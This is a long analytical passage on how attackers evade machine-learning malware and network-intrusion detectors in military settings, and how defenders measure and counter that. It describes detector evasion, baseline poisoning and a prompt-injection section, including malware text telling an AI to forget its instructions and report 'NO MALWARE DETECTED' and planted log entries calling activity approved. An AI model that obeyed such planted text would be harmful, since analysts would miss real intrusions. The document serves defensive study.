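Here P is a program and P′ is any program the attacker can make from it. The function φ turns a program into measurements, f turns the measurements into a score, and τ is the alarm threshold. If the detector flags P, it must also flag every P′. This always holds if the detector is monotonic, meaning that raising a measurement never lowers the score, and the attacker can only raise the measurements.

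An attacker can lower many common measurements without removing anything from the file. For example, if 200 of a file's 1,000 bytes have a suspicious value, appending 1,000 bytes with other values lowers their share from 20% to 10%. Gimenez and colleagues therefore chose 40 measurements by hand that are difficult to lower without the source code, such as the number of sections and the number of imported functions.

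They then attacked several detectors with eight methods from a public toolkit, allowing each method 60 seconds per file. For each detector they used 200 malicious files that it had correctly flagged, so the detection rate before the attack was 100%. A file counted as still detected only if all eight attacks failed. The AUC column shows how well each detector separated malicious from harmless files without an attack.

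| Detector | AUC without attack | Still detected after attack |
|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees, EMBER measurements | 97.5% | 75% |
| Monotonic boosted trees, EMBER measurements | 92.7% | 73.5% |
| Boosted trees, 40 chosen measurements | 92.3% | 99% |
| Random forest, 40 chosen measurements | 94.6% | 98.5% |
| Monotonic boosted trees, 40 chosen measurements | 76.2% | 100% |

Making the trees monotonic did not help with the EMBER measurements, because an attacker can lower many of them. The full guarantee required both changes and made the detector much worse at separating malicious files from harmless ones. At an AUC of 76.2%, it ranks a harmless file above a malicious one in almost a quarter of pairs, compared with one pair in 40 for the ordinary trees. In principle, legitimate software that resembles malware causes many of these errors. A remote-support tool, for example, may need both of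 the keylogger's functions, and in a monotonic detector its ordinary features can no longer count in its favour.

Giving up the formal guarantee made the trade-off much better. The random forest had an AUC about two points lower than one that used the EMBER measurements, and attackers got only three of the 200 files past it. Another approach kept only the EMBER measurements that had never fallen in 1,033 example attacks. Boosted trees trained on these measurements had an AUC of 93.8%, and no attack succeeded. Adversarial training, which adds altered malware to the training data, left accuracy intact, and the detectors caught about 95% of the attacked files. But the example attacks seem to have come from the same toolkit as the test attacks, so these defences may do less well against other attack methods.

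Gimenez and colleagues also built a system called ERDALT, which learns to combine measurements. An attacker might replace the system function CreateFile with a near-equivalent, CreateFileEx. This lowers the count for one function and raises the count for the other by the same amount, so a detector that uses their sum is unaffected. ERDALT had an AUC of 93.0% and still caught 96% of the attacked files.

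The hand-picked measurements resist someone who alters finished malware, but offer less protection against the original author, who has the source code. The Mac program that SentinelLABS analysed looks up its system functions only when it runs, which keeps their names out of the list that a static detector would read. A military opponent that writes its own malware can do this from the start.

### Guarantees for small changes

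Other certified detectors guarantee that no change below a certain size can reverse the verdict. One common method cuts a file into pieces, judges each piece separately and takes a majority vote. Suppose a detector judges seven of a file's ten pieces malicious and three harmless. If an attacker adds three harmless pieces, the vote is seven to six and the verdict holds. If the attacker adds five, the vote is seven to eight and the malware passes, because the change is larger than the guarantee covers.

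In *EXE-Bench*, Ponte and colleagues attacked the detectors with 5,000 programs, in some cases inserting megabytes of material copied from harmless software. Their robustness score is roughly the average detection rate as the amount of inserted material grows.

| Basic detector | Robustness, basic version | Robustness, six certified versions |
|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees, EMBER measurements | 0.80 | none tested |
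| BBDnn | 0.79 | 0.45–0.62 |
| MalConv | 0.18 | 0.05–0.14 |
| NGramConv | 0.06 | 0.04–0.15 |
| AvastStyleConv | 0.01 | 0.04–0.19 |

Certification helped the two weakest networks a little and made the two stronger ones worse, even though the certified versions had an easier test. Attacking them directly took too much computing power, so they faced only attacks built against other detectors. An uncertified model with well-chosen measurements did better than all of them.

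BBDnn's good result needs some caution because the detector reads only about the first 100 kilobytes of a file, so it probably missed much of the inserted material. It would also miss harmful code beyond that point, which an attacker who knew about the limit could exploit.

*Towards Certified Malware Detection* (Giri, Nicolazzo and colleagues, 2026) applies a related method to a file's measurements instead of its bytes. The detector hides some measurements, adds noise to others and takes a vote over many such versions. The paper reports certified robustness against malware that rewrites its own code. The guarantee again covers only changes within a certain distance of the original, so its value depends on whether an attacker can make larger changes without breaking the program.

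### Signatures, models and a sandbox together

Another layer of defence may still detect a file that gets past a static model. To measure this, Ponte, Demetrio and colleagues built an open pipeline with 236 signatures, a decision-tree model and a behaviour model. Its fastest configuration detected about 96% of ordinary malware at a false positive rate of about 1%. The researchers then altered 700 malicious programs by inserting sections from harmless software or appending up to 1.5 kilobytes.

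In the most robust configuration, signatures stopped about 75% of the attacks when the attacker didn't know them and about 25% when the attacker did. Some of the protection probably arose because the material inserted by the attack sometimes matched a signature, which an attacker who knew the signatures could avoid. Vendors often store signatures on the protected computer, so an opponent who captures one working laptop may be able to extract them.

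In the fast configuration, attackers could also avoid the behaviour model. The detector ran a program only if the static model's score was inconclusive, and it passed any file that the static model gave a malware probability of 3.7% or less, so an attacker only had to lower the score to that limit. The behaviour model was trained on only 3,373 records of program behaviour, compared with 67,611 in the robust version, and it stopped almost none of the attacks that reached it.

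The robust configuration ran every file that the earlier layers hadn't settled, and took at least four seconds per file on average. A headquarters that received 100,000 attachments a day would need about five machines running it around the clock, which an armed force could easily afford for email. On an endpoint, a user who opens a program may not want to wait, so some products run the static model locally and the behaviour analysis in the cloud. Malware that passes the local check may then do its damage before the second verdict arrives. An isolated network can't reach the cloud, so it needs its own sandbox to get a second verdict.

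These tests probably overstate how well the pipeline resists attack. Ponte and colleagues attacked only the signatures and the static model, then tried the altered programs on the full pipeline. They did not optimise attacks against the full pipeline, because each attempt would have meant waiting for the emulator, and they did not try to disguise the programs' behaviour.

### Malware that addresses AI analysts

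Analysts increasingly use large language models to explain what an unfamiliar program does. Attackers can exploit this with a different technique, prompt injection, in which a file contains text that the model treats as an instruction. An intelligence unit that used such a tool to sort thousands of files from captured drives would be giving it text written by the enemy.

Check Point Research's *In the Wild* (2025) describes an early example, a program called Skynet that an anonymous user in the Netherlands uploaded to VirusTotal in June 2025. It contained a message telling any AI model to forget its instructions, act as a calculator and reply "NO MALWARE DETECTED". Check Point Research tried the file on OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4.1, and both ignored the message. The program looked unfinished, and its author's purpose is unclear.

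The Mac program from 2026 is more elaborate, and SentinelLABS attributes it with high confidence to a cluster of activity aligned with North Korea. It contains 38 fake system messages about expired sessions, full disks and exhausted memory, surrounded by markers that imitate those analysis software uses to separate its own instructions from a suspicious file. The messages are meant to make the model stop, cut its analysis short or refuse to continue, rather than judge the file clean. SentinelLABS reports no test of whether this works. It also mentions two other cases, including leaked code with a text string intended to stop Anthropic's Claude Code from analysing it.

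These cases show that malware authors consider AI analysis worth attacking, but in the only published test among them the attack failed, and that test used models from April 2025. The effect of a successful attack would depend on how people use the tool. Interrupting the analysis would only cause a delay if the file then goes to a human, but it would let the malware through if the software treats interrupted files as harmless. The messages may also make the malware easier to detect, since a simple text search would find them and few ordinary programs contain dozens of fake errors addressed to an AI model.

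### Packing and rewriting

Attackers may not need such elaborate methods. Malware authors have long used packers, which compress or encrypt a program and restore it in memory when it runs, so a static detector can't read the original code and text. They can also rewrite the program. Antivirus products identified a packer in 99,235 of the EMBER2024 files, a number equal to about 6% of the malicious files. The true share is probably higher because many antivirus verdicts don't include this detail.

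The robustness studies don't show whether packing works better than computed additions. *EXE-Bench* used only unpacked programs for its attacks, and the pipeline study did not measure the effect of packing separately. One disadvantage of packing is that it leaves traces. Packed files often cause errors when software tries to read their structure, and EMBER2024 includes 88 measurements that record such errors and warnings. The restored program also behaves as it did before packing, so a sandbox may detect it.

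The objection is stronger for rewriting, at least when the opponent is a state. Appending text is most useful to attackers who have someone else's malware and can't change its code, as the CERT Coordination Center stressed in the Cylance case. An intelligence service can write a new program, and the static model in EMBER2024 was noticeably weaker against families absent from its training data. The static engines on VirusTotal missed the Mac program for a month, and nothing in SentinelLABS's analysis suggests that its author computed changes against a detector. By early June, Apple's built-in protection had a rule for the file, but the rule matched only the file's digest and would miss an altered copy. A monotonic detector would make recycled malware harder to disguise but would do much less against a program designed from the start to look ordinary.

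Behaviour analysis covers both cases, but not reliably. Even the half-finished Skynet program looked for signs of a sandbox, such as the names of virtual-machine products, before it did anything else. On an isolated network with a small, fixed set of software, administrators can apply a stricter rule and let computers run only programs whose digests are on an approved list. Altering malware to lower its score is then pointless, because no altered version will be on the list. But staff must approve every update, and the rule doesn't help with malicious documents that an approved program opens, or with captured drives, where every file is unfamiliar.

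## Can an intruder pass as normal traffic on a military network?

A list of approved programs does little against an intruder who logs in with a stolen password and uses only programs on the list. The defenders have no suspicious file to examine, so they must notice the activity itself, such as a logon at an odd hour, a connection between two machines that never exchanged data before, or a large transfer to an outside address. The intruder wants this activity to look like ordinary work.

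### Flow records, packets and host logs

Most network detectors work from flow records. A flow is the two-way exchange of packets between two machines over one connection, up to a time limit. Software reduces each flow to a row of numbers, such as its duration, the packets and bytes in each direction, and the average gap between packets. These numbers are available even if the traffic is encrypted, and they take little storage. A detector that processes the packets themselves can use more information, such as the name of a requested website or the bytes of a known exploit, but encryption hides much of it.

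Host logs record activity on the computers themselves, including logons, the programs that start and the files those programs open. Provenance-based detectors join these records into a graph, in which an email program might save a document, the document start a command shell, and the shell open a connection. The chain may be unusual even if each event is ordinary. According to *How Benchmarks and Evaluation Protocols Shape Conclusions in Provenance-Based Intrusion Detection* (2026), simple models match or beat elaborate ones in many published tests of such detectors, a result that may have more to do with the test data than with the models.

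A classifier trained on labelled attacks can fail to detect a new kind of attack. Zaro (2026) measured this in *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization*, using a public set of flow records that contains six families of attack. Zaro set each detector's threshold so that 1% of harmless flows would raise an alarm, then retrained the detectors with one family left out and tested them on that family.

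| Detector | Attacks caught, family in training data | Attacks caught, family left out |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 100% | 76% |
| Boosted trees | 100% | 40% |
| Convolutional network | 99.9% | 26% |
| Transformer network | 99.9% | 23% |

The results in the first column look better than they should because near-identical flows from the same attack appear in both the training and the test data. The second column is an average over the six families.

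Anomaly detectors need no examples of attacks, but the two that Zaro trained on harmless flows alone did not close the gap. A new attack doesn't have to produce unusual traffic. For example, a program that guesses passwords opens many short connections to a login server, as does a tool that checks whether the server is running.

### What the British and US militaries have disclosed

The UK Ministry of Defence began testing machine learning for cyber defence in early 2019, aiming to find anomalies in more data than analysts could read. *Machine Learning for Cyber Defence* (2020), a post by the ministry's IT organisation, Defence Digital, describes how the project moved on to real Defence network data and then into live service. But the one live tool the post explains in detail extracts computer names from free text so that analysts can find the same machine in several datasets. The post is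 good evidence that the ministry runs machine learning on live network data, but weaker evidence that a model decides which traffic is hostile.

A larger research project, Autonomous Resilient Cyber Defence (ARCD), ended in March 2025. The *ARCD Track 1 Newsletter*, from Frazer-Nash, the consultancy that led much of the work, reports more than 100 tasks and over £20 million of research. It also says that the ministry cannot add human defenders fast enough to match the volume of attacks. Many tasks concerned software that responds to an attack, for example on a drone or a replica of a warship's control system. Others are relevant to detection. One produced a system that sorts network addresses into critical and non-critical by their traffic patterns, and another put a filter in front of a traffic classifier to remove adversarial changes and warn the operator about them.

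The US defence research agency DARPA has funded similar work. Its Cyber-Hunting at Scale programme sought automated tools to find unfamiliar attacks on very large networks, and its Transparent Computing programme released host logs from exercises in which a hired team attacked monitored machines. ARCD was also linked to DARPA through BAE Systems, which worked with teams from the agency's CASTLE programme to test defensive software against unfamiliar opponents and network layouts.

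### Secret data and a moving baseline

Records of military traffic show which units exist, whom they contact and when, so armed forces rarely share them. Armed forces also have few confirmed intrusions to learn from. Frazer-Nash lists scarce labelled data and barriers to moving data between security domains among the problems that ARCD tried to solve.

One response was to generate the traffic with software bots, which Cambridge Consultants built to imitate three kinds of military user. In a second phase, the bots answered emails and simulated meetings, lunch breaks and voice calls in which speakers talked over one another. A language model wrote their emails, but the quality fell quickly after the first message in an exchange. The bots can supply background traffic for training a defensive model, though Frazer-Nash says someone still has to compare their behaviour with that of real users.

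Normal activity on a military network also changes abruptly. A brigade that deploys moves its traffic from fixed cables to satellite links, works different hours and contacts new headquarters. An exercise may cause the same changes for just two weeks. Zaro found a smaller effect of this kind even in five days of office-style traffic. Three of the detectors, trained on the earlier flows with thresholds meant to give a 1% false positive rate, had rates between 1.4% and 1.6% on the later flows.

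Intrusion detectors lose more accuracy when they are moved to a different network. *Cross-Domain Generalization Failure in Lightweight Intrusion Detection Models for IIoT Networks* (2026) cites a study in which four classifiers had near-perfect accuracy on one dataset but did no better than chance on three others. A model that a supplier trained on a company's traffic may therefore need retraining before it works on a military base.

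### The faults in CICIDS2017

Zaro used a corrected version of CICIDS2017, one of the most popular public intrusion detection datasets. The Canadian Institute for Cybersecurity made the original in July 2017. Over five days, software imitated users on a small network while staff attacked it with ready-made tools. *Troubleshooting an Intrusion Detection Dataset* (Engelen, Rimmer and Joosen, 2021) reported errors at nearly every stage of the original's production.

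The worst problem was how the software that built the flow records handled the end of a connection. In TCP, the protocol that carries most web and email traffic, a connection closes when both sides have sent a packet marked FIN, but the software ended the record at the first one. The remaining packets became a second, meaningless flow with the same label as the real one, and these leftovers made up 25.9% of the dataset. A classifier could recognise the leftovers of different attacks by quirks of the attack tools, without learning anything about the attacks.

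The labels were also unreliable because the Canadian team had marked every connection between an attacker's address and a victim's address during a certain period as an attack, even though many of those connections had failed or carried no data. One tool for overloading web servers was so outdated that it closed the connections it was supposed to hold open.

Engelen and colleagues rebuilt the flows, relabelled the empty connections as harmless and retrained a random forest. The table shows some changes in the number of flows and the F1 score.

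| Attack | Flows before | Flows after | F1 before | F1 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Botnet | 1,956 | 738 | 0.60 | 0.99 |
| Password guessing on a website | 1,507 | 151 | 0.77 | 0.95 |
| Cross-site scripting | 652 | 27 | 0.18 | 0.79 |
| Infiltration | 36 | 32 | 0.81 | 0.91 |
| Port scan | 158,842 | 159,023 | 0.99 | 0.97 |

The overall score was 0.99 both before and after, because harmless flows and a few very common attacks account for most of the average. A researcher who looked only at that score would have missed the problem.

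Some of the improvement came from counting infected machines' failed attempts to reach the botnet's controller as harmless in the corrected data. About two-thirds of their attempts had failed. This labelling is reasonable for a detector that judges each flow separately, but an operator would still want to know about the failed attempts because they mean that a machine is infected.

*Errors in the CICIDS2017 dataset and the significant differences in detection performances* describes further faults: duplicated packets, packets in the wrong order and attacks without labels. Liu, Engelen and colleagues (2022) examined both CICIDS2017 and its 2018 successor in *Error Prevalence in NIDS datasets*, and Zaro used their improved version.

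A dataset can have correct labels and still be too narrow in design. Flood, Engelen and colleagues (2024), in *Bad Design Smells in Benchmark NIDS Datasets*, examined seven public datasets and found dubious design choices in all of them. In CICIDS2017, every attack meant to overload a server requested the same web page, so in 97% of these flows the server sent back about 11,595 bytes, a value that no harmless flow had. A published neural network that used 100 numbers per flow reached an F1 score of 0.997 on these attacks, and Flood and colleagues matched it with a random forest that used only three.

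The infiltration row matters most to an armed force because it represents an intruder who has taken over a machine inside the network. It has only 36 flows, too few for Zaro to use.

### Ninety-nine true alarms among ten thousand

The earlier example network, with 10 million flows a day and a false positive rate of 0.1%, produces about 10,000 false alarms a day. If 100 of the flows are malicious and the detector catches 99% of them, it also raises 99 true alarms, so only about one alarm in a hundred is correct. If each alarm takes three minutes to check, checking them all takes 505 hours a day, or 63 people working eight-hour shifts.

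Catching more of the malicious flows hardly raises the share of alarms that are correct, because catching the last one adds only one true alarm. For half of the alarms to be correct, the false positive rate would have to fall to about one in 100,000. Zaro's threshold of 1% would produce 100,000 false alarms a day on this network. A stricter threshold would catch even fewer of the unfamiliar attacks.

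This problem is hard to see in public datasets because they contain so many attacks. In the original CICIDS2017, about one flow in five is labelled as an attack. The detector in the example would be right in 99.6% of its alarms on that dataset, compared with 1% on the military network.

Analysts can better distinguish an intrusion from false alarms by counting alarms per machine. If the 10 million flows are spread evenly over 5,000 machines, each machine produces 2,000 flows and about two false alarms a day. If all 100 malicious flows come from one machine, it produces about 101 alarms and stands out. A rule that reports only machines with more than ten alarms would wrongly report one about every 24 days if false alarms were independent. Often they aren't, because one new backup program can trigger hundreds on the same machine. An intruder can also defeat the rule by spreading the malicious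 flows over many machines, but would have to break into each of them.

### What an intruder can change

An attacker targeting a web server chooses what to send and when, but not how the server responds. Zaro judged that such an attacker controls 42 of the 82 numbers, including the sizes and timing of outgoing packets, and did not change the server's responses, the protocol fields or the flags that open and close a connection.

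The intruder can change these numbers only by changing the real traffic, which must still work, just as a malicious file must still work after it is altered. To halve the average packet size without sending less data, for example, the intruder has to send twice as many packets, which may lengthen the connection.

An intruder sometimes controls both ends of a connection, though. When malware on an infected laptop sends files to a server that the intruder rents, the intruder can pad the replies as well as the requests. Stealing data is one of the main reasons to enter a military network, so Zaro's list probably understates what an intruder can do at that stage. The defenders still control the network in between, so they can block or delay traffic and keep a record of it that the intruder can't alter.

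### Edited tables and altered packets

Many studies skip these difficulties by editing the table of flow records. *Enhancing Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2026) trains one neural network to produce misleading rows of numbers and others to recognise them. It uses two older datasets with known weaknesses. One of them, NSL-KDD, descends from a 1999 DARPA dataset that simulated a US Air Force network and has long-known faults.

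The other, UNSW-NB15, has a flaw that makes evasion trivial. Flood and colleagues found that the protocol and a counter called time to live, which falls by one at each router, separate harmless from malicious flows with 98% accuracy. This difference is a by-product of the test network and is unrelated to how the attacks work. They changed only the protocol and timing entries in the table to make each attack look like UDP, a simpler protocol than TCP, and gave the counter a value typical of harmless traffic. The edited rows evaded every model they tried. By comparison, a published gradient-based method always evaded the model it had used to compute the changes, but it evaded other neural networks 79% of the time and a decision tree 17% of the time. However, a real attack on a web server that expects TCP would get no answer over UDP, so the perfect score doesn't show whether anyone could carry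 out the attack.

Nassiri and colleagues (2026), in *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models*, acknowledge this limit in their evasion tests. They edit rows without checking that any traffic could produce them, and treat the result as evidence of a weakness in the model rather than proof of a feasible attack. *Out of Sync, Out of Sight* (2026) argues that success rates from edited tables systematically overestimate what an attacker can achieve.

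*A Hard-Label Black-Box Evasion Attack against ML-based Malicious Traffic Detection Systems* (2025) presents NetMasquerade, which alters the packets in malicious traffic until the traffic resembles harmless traffic. It first learns common patterns from harmless packets, then uses reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error with rewards, to choose small modifications. "Hard-label" means the attacker sees only the detector's verdict on each attempt, without a score to show whether a change helped.

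On a live network, an attacker cannot take back a packet after sending it. *Out of Sync, Out of Sight* describes an attack that predicts the final statistics of an unfinished flow and uses them to choose the next change. It evaded most of the tested classifiers at least 64.2% of the time. *Enhancing Network Intrusion Detection Systems* reports that an earlier attack on traffic rather than tabular data achieved over 97%. Working with real packets therefore makes evasion harder but does not prevent it.

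These results seem to contradict Zaro, who edited tables and still found that evasion mostly failed. Even under the strongest attack, which could roughly double a typical number, detection of known attacks stayed between 90.9% and 99.7%. One likely reason is that Zaro's attacker had to stay near the original flow, while NetMasquerade imitates harmless traffic. The detectors may also have relied on numbers the attacker could not change. If those numbers were quirks of the Canadian test network, the detectors resisted attack for a reason that would not apply on a base.

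Zaro originally planned to use the altered attacks as stand-ins for new ones, and included the families left out of training only as a check. The check showed that the altered attacks were poor stand-ins, because detectors that caught nearly all of them missed most flows from an unfamiliar family. On this evidence, an intruder is more likely to evade a detector by using a technique absent from its training data than by computing changes to a familiar one.

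*Out of Sync, Out of Sight* notes that the packet-level attacks that make no queries also need training data representative of the victim's network. This favours armed forces, because an intruder who wants to resemble a deployed brigade's logistics server has to observe it first, probably from inside the network, whereas office traffic is easy to record. Brink and colleagues add that detectors in this field use such varied data that an attack on one model can't simply be reused against another.

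### Raising the baseline slowly

An intruder who can't match the normal traffic may be able to change what the detector treats as normal. For example, a server might usually send 40 megabytes a night and have an alarm limit of 80. If that limit is fixed, an intruder who adds 30 megabytes a night needs 100 nights to steal three gigabytes.

Suppose instead that the detector updates its average m every night from the latest total x:

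m′ = 0.9m + 0.1x

The alarm limit stays 40 megabytes above the average. If the intruder keeps the total 30 megabytes above the average, the average rises by 3 megabytes a night. The intruder can add 30 megabytes on the first night, 33 on the second and 36 on the third. At this rate, the theft takes 37 nights. By then the average has reached 151 megabytes, so a later theft can be much faster.

A second detector with a fixed baseline would raise an alarm on the fifth night, when the total reaches 82 megabytes. It would also raise an alarm whenever an exercise doubled the server's traffic, and an administrator who resets the baseline for the exercise may include the intruder's traffic in the new one. The intruder also needs some idea of the update rule, since too large a step triggers the alarm.

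Poisoning avoids the main weakness of edited tables because all the misleading traffic is real. Nassiri and colleagues studied a related method against tabular foundation models, which classify a new row by comparing it with labelled examples the user supplies at the time. Their poisoning used real, unmodified flows as the examples. An intruder would still have to influence which flows the defender picks.

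ARCD studied poisoning in federated learning, where several units train a model on their own data and share only the changes to its weights. This suits armed forces because the traffic never leaves the unit. Frazer-Nash reports that the method showed potential against poisoning, but that the problem remains hard when the units' data differ. A ship and an army headquarters have very different traffic, so a legitimate update from either can look as odd as a poisoned one.

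### Text planted in logs

Unlike flow records, which are numeric, logs contain text, and outsiders write some of it. Anyone who tries to log in to a server chooses the user name, and the server records it even if the attempt fails. Outsiders can also get text into logs through web requests, file names and computer names. If a language model reads the log, an intruder can write in the user name field that the activity is approved maintenance and needs no report. This is prompt injection, as in the malware that carried messages for AI analysts, but it may not require a successful break-in.

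The 10,000 daily false alarms give defenders a strong reason to use such an assistant. If it closes 99% of them, people have about a hundred left to check. But if planted text gets it to close the 99 true alarms too, the analysts will see only false alarms and miss the intruder. The harm is smaller if the assistant can summarise alerts but not close them.

In an ARCD experiment, the company Tulpa had several language models defend a simulated network, each with a separate role such as reading logs, detecting attacks or choosing a response. They scored −125.4 on average, compared with −273 for a conventional learning agent (scores nearer zero are better). But they often took unpredictable or inappropriate actions, which Frazer-Nash attributes partly to a bias towards words that were repeated or stood at certain places in the prompt. An intruder who can write to the log could try to exploit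 this bias by repeating words. The summary of the task mentions no such attempt, so it is unknown how well planted text would work.

Developers can reduce the risk by shortening long entries and removing text that an alert doesn't need. They can also let a model that uses only numbers set an alert's priority, so that no wording can lower it. But analysts need some of the text, because a strange user name may be the best clue to who is attacking.

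### Cheaper attempts

Anthropic reported in November 2025 that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used its Claude Code tool to attack about thirty organisations, succeeding in a few cases. The company estimated that the model did 80% to 90% of the work, while people made a handful of decisions in each operation. The attackers relied mainly on ordinary open-source tools. The model's output also contained errors, such as supposedly stolen passwords that did not work. Anthropic was reporting on its own product and had information that outsiders lacked.

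The main change to the threat model is that trying again takes less effort. An attacker who would once have needed a team for each target can now accept a low success rate and try many targets. If one attempt has a 5% chance of getting into a network, one attempt on each of thirty networks has a 79% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.95³⁰). Software that can make the attempts and interpret the detector's verdicts also makes an attack like NetMasquerade, which improves by trial and error, more practical.

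Repetition is less useful against one alert defender. If each failed attempt has a 20% chance of prompting an investigation, ten failed attempts have an 89% chance of prompting at least one (1 − 0.8¹⁰). Automation helps more when the attack requires patience. Thirty-seven nights of small transfers would be tedious for a person, but a program can wait that long with almost no extra effort.

### Stolen passwords and legitimate tools

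An intruder may be able to pass as normal traffic without attacking a machine-learning model. In February 2024, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and its partners published an advisory on Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state group that had broken into American critical infrastructure, including in Guam, where the United States has large bases. The group used valid accounts and the administration tools already on the machines, neither of which required an attack on a model, and it had kept its access to some networks for at least five years. This is consistent with the research that found no real attackers computing gradients, although victims who failed to detect an intruder for five years might also fail to detect a subtle evasion of a model.

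A malicious insider, like such an intruder, has a valid account and legitimate tools, and two ARCD tasks show how hard this activity is to classify. In one, Decision Lab and Actica Consulting used synthetic records of 2,000 employees over 17 months. Their model explained its decisions well but classified malicious behaviour poorly, and they blamed the dataset for the poor classification. In the other, a different model could sometimes tell malicious users from innocent ones even though their behaviour overlapped heavily, but its performance varied with the user and the scenario.

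An intruder with stolen credentials may still be detected by behaving differently from the account's owner. If someone using a supply officer's account suddenly lists every server on the network, that is suspicious even if each command is permitted. System administrators do this every week, so their accounts are more useful to an intruder. Requiring a smartcard at login makes a stolen password useless on its own, but an intruder who already controls the administrator's laptop can wait until the card is in the reader and work through the open session.

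## How much the attacker must know about the model

An intruder with access to an administrator's open session may be able to copy the network detector, including its weights and alarm thresholds. Armed forces try to keep such details secret, but it isn't clear how much this helps. If an attack built on one model usually works on others, an opponent can do most of the damage without stealing anything.

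An attacker who has the model's parameters, or weights, can compute gradients on the real model. One who lacks them may still know the architecture (the type, number and arrangement of layers) or have the training data, either of which helps in building a stand-in model. Other attackers can't see inside the model but can submit inputs and record the answers. The least informed attacker knows only that the other side uses some model for the job.

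*Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* (2025) divides black-box attacks into query-based ones, which require the model's outputs, and transfer-based ones, which the attacker computes on a substitute model. Outsiders may be unable to get any outputs from a guarded military model, but nobody can stop them from building a substitute.

### RAND's test on small photographs

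Zhang and colleagues' attack on Blue's small image classifier also shows how much each piece of knowledge helps Red. The attack cut the classifier's accuracy from 73% to 8% when Red had full knowledge and to 18% when Red had none. The images came from CIFAR-10, a public collection of photographs only 32 pixels square.

When Red, the attacker, didn't know the design of Blue's model, it used a stand-in model with 32 hidden layers instead of Blue's 64. When Red lacked Blue's training data, it put together its own. With neither the design nor the data, Red still did 55 percentage points of damage, or 85% of the 65 points it did with both.

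When the attacker knew either the model's design or its training data, Blue's accuracy fell by another two or three points. When the attacker knew both, it fell by eight, to 10%. Knowing the weights as well lowered it by only two more points, to 8%. A force that discovers its model has been stolen therefore gains little by retraining the same design on the same data. The stolen copy would be a very good stand-in for the new model, and on these figures accuracy under attack would recover by only two points.

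The simple dataset and the digital attack limit how far these numbers apply to military systems. The model mislabelled more than a quarter of ordinary pictures, so further errors were probably easy to cause, and Red could change every pixel directly. In RAND's drone flights, Red knew everything about the detectors, but its printed patches still failed from most heights. When the target is a model that finds aircraft, distance may therefore hinder an attacker more than not knowing the model's details.

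The experiment may also understate how much the weights help an attacker. Red used a simple one-step attack, and a stronger attack computed on Blue's own weights would probably push accuracy below 8%. Zhang and colleagues recommend that the US Department of Defense run similar tests on the models it uses.

### Spare models and scrambled pixels

Zhang and colleagues also tried two defences that depend on keeping something secret from Red. The first is the reserve of spare models, but each of these learns from only part of the data, which weakens it. Three models, each trained on a third of the data, had 10% to 12% accuracy under the black-box attack, compared with 18% for one model trained on all of it.

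A rough calculation shows when splitting the data to train spare models would help. Suppose Blue always replaces a stolen model in time, so its accuracy under attack stays at about 11%. Without spare models, accuracy under attack is 18% if the weights are safe and 8% if Red has them. The two policies give the same expected accuracy when the chance of theft is 70%, since 0.3 × 18 + 0.7 × 8 = 11. Below that, splitting the data does more harm than good, even before counting the models' lower accuracy on ordinary images.

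In the second defence, Blue shuffles the pixels of every image in a way that Red can't easily copy. This made Red's attacks much less effective regardless of what else Red knew, but it also cut the model's accuracy by 20%, because this kind of network detects patterns among neighbouring pixels. Blue must keep the shuffling order secret and can't change it without retraining the model. A thief who takes the image-preparation software along with the weights also gets the order. Zhang and colleagues left what Red could do after learning about the defences to later research.

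### Transfer between different detectors

Red's substitute models in that experiment were closely related to Blue's model. More recent studies have tested patches against detectors with quite different designs, though mostly with street-level cameras.

*Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (2026) reports that patches trained on detectors from the YOLO family also worked against Faster R-CNN, which has a different architecture, and vice versa. Patches also transferred well between versions of YOLO. An armed force that upgrades to a newer version of the same detector may therefore remain vulnerable to patches made for the old one.

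*Towards an End-to-End (E2E) Adversarial Learning and Application in the Physical World* (2025) tested patches made against Faster R-CNN on several other detectors, including YOLOv11. Patches developed and applied in the physical world lowered detection confidence by 52.4% on average, compared with 39.1% for purely digital ones. The larger drop would reduce a score of 0.9 to 0.43, below a reporting threshold of 0.5. But results for one object, a stop sign, varied between detectors, so the average is a poor guide to any single case.

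A difference in image resolution can weaken transfer considerably. *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* reports that patches trained on low-resolution pictures usually do badly in high-resolution road scenes. In the RAND experiment, however, blurring Red's training pictures weakened its attack by only two points. Training one patch against a varied group of detectors can improve an attacker's chances of fooling a detector outside the group.

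There is less evidence that attacks transfer between models for images taken from above. Woo and Lee describe the transferability of physical attacks on aerial images as relatively underexplored, and Shrestha and colleagues note that a patch computed for one detector may not fool another. Their computed decals did only slightly better against detectors than ordinary decals of the same size, so a decal that seems to transfer may work only because it covers part of the vehicle.

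Shrestha and colleagues also tested CLIPSeg, which marks whatever a user describes in words. An opponent can download this public model and its weights but won't know whether the analysts type "aircraft", "bomber" or the name of a particular type. The researchers point out that an experimenter can try the same patch against different descriptions without retraining it. An attacker could do the same, so a secret search phrase is probably weak protection if there are only a few sensible choices.

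Attacks also transfer unevenly between security models. The gradient-based attack that Flood and colleagues tried on edited traffic tables worked far better against other neural networks than against a decision tree. It may therefore be worth keeping the general type of model secret, although a determined opponent could prepare for both types.

### What an opponent can learn in each use

The same secrecy rule protects an aircraft detector, a malware detection product and a network detector to very different degrees. The table covers cases where the opponent has not yet broken into the system that runs the model.

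| Knowledge | Aircraft finder | Commercial malware detector | Network detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Out of reach on a guarded server | Inside the product, if it runs locally | Out of reach on the defender's server |
| Architecture | A guess from published detectors | Reverse engineering of the product | A guess, or study of a similar product |
| Training data | Similar public images | Similar files from sharing services | Little without access to the network |
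| Answers to queries | None | As many as the buyer wants | Only visible reactions |

An attacker can't see the detections or confidence scores that a classified imagery model produces, but it can download YOLO and train it on the public xView satellite images. It also owns the aircraft it wants to hide, so it can photograph them from every angle in any weather and may have better pictures of them than the analysts do. It could then look for a pattern that fools several public detectors at once. However, it can't test the pattern on the real model, and it may be reluctant to risk its aircraft on an untested guess. If the analysts use a commercial service, a front company might be able to buy access to the same service and test the pattern there.

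Secrecy gives the least protection to a malware detector on general sale. An opponent can install the product on a computer with no network connection, where the vendor won't see the tests. In experiments by Ponte and colleagues, reading a file's static measurements took 0.26 seconds. At that speed, one computer could try about 330,000 altered files a day. The opponent can also study the product itself, as researchers did to bypass Cylance.

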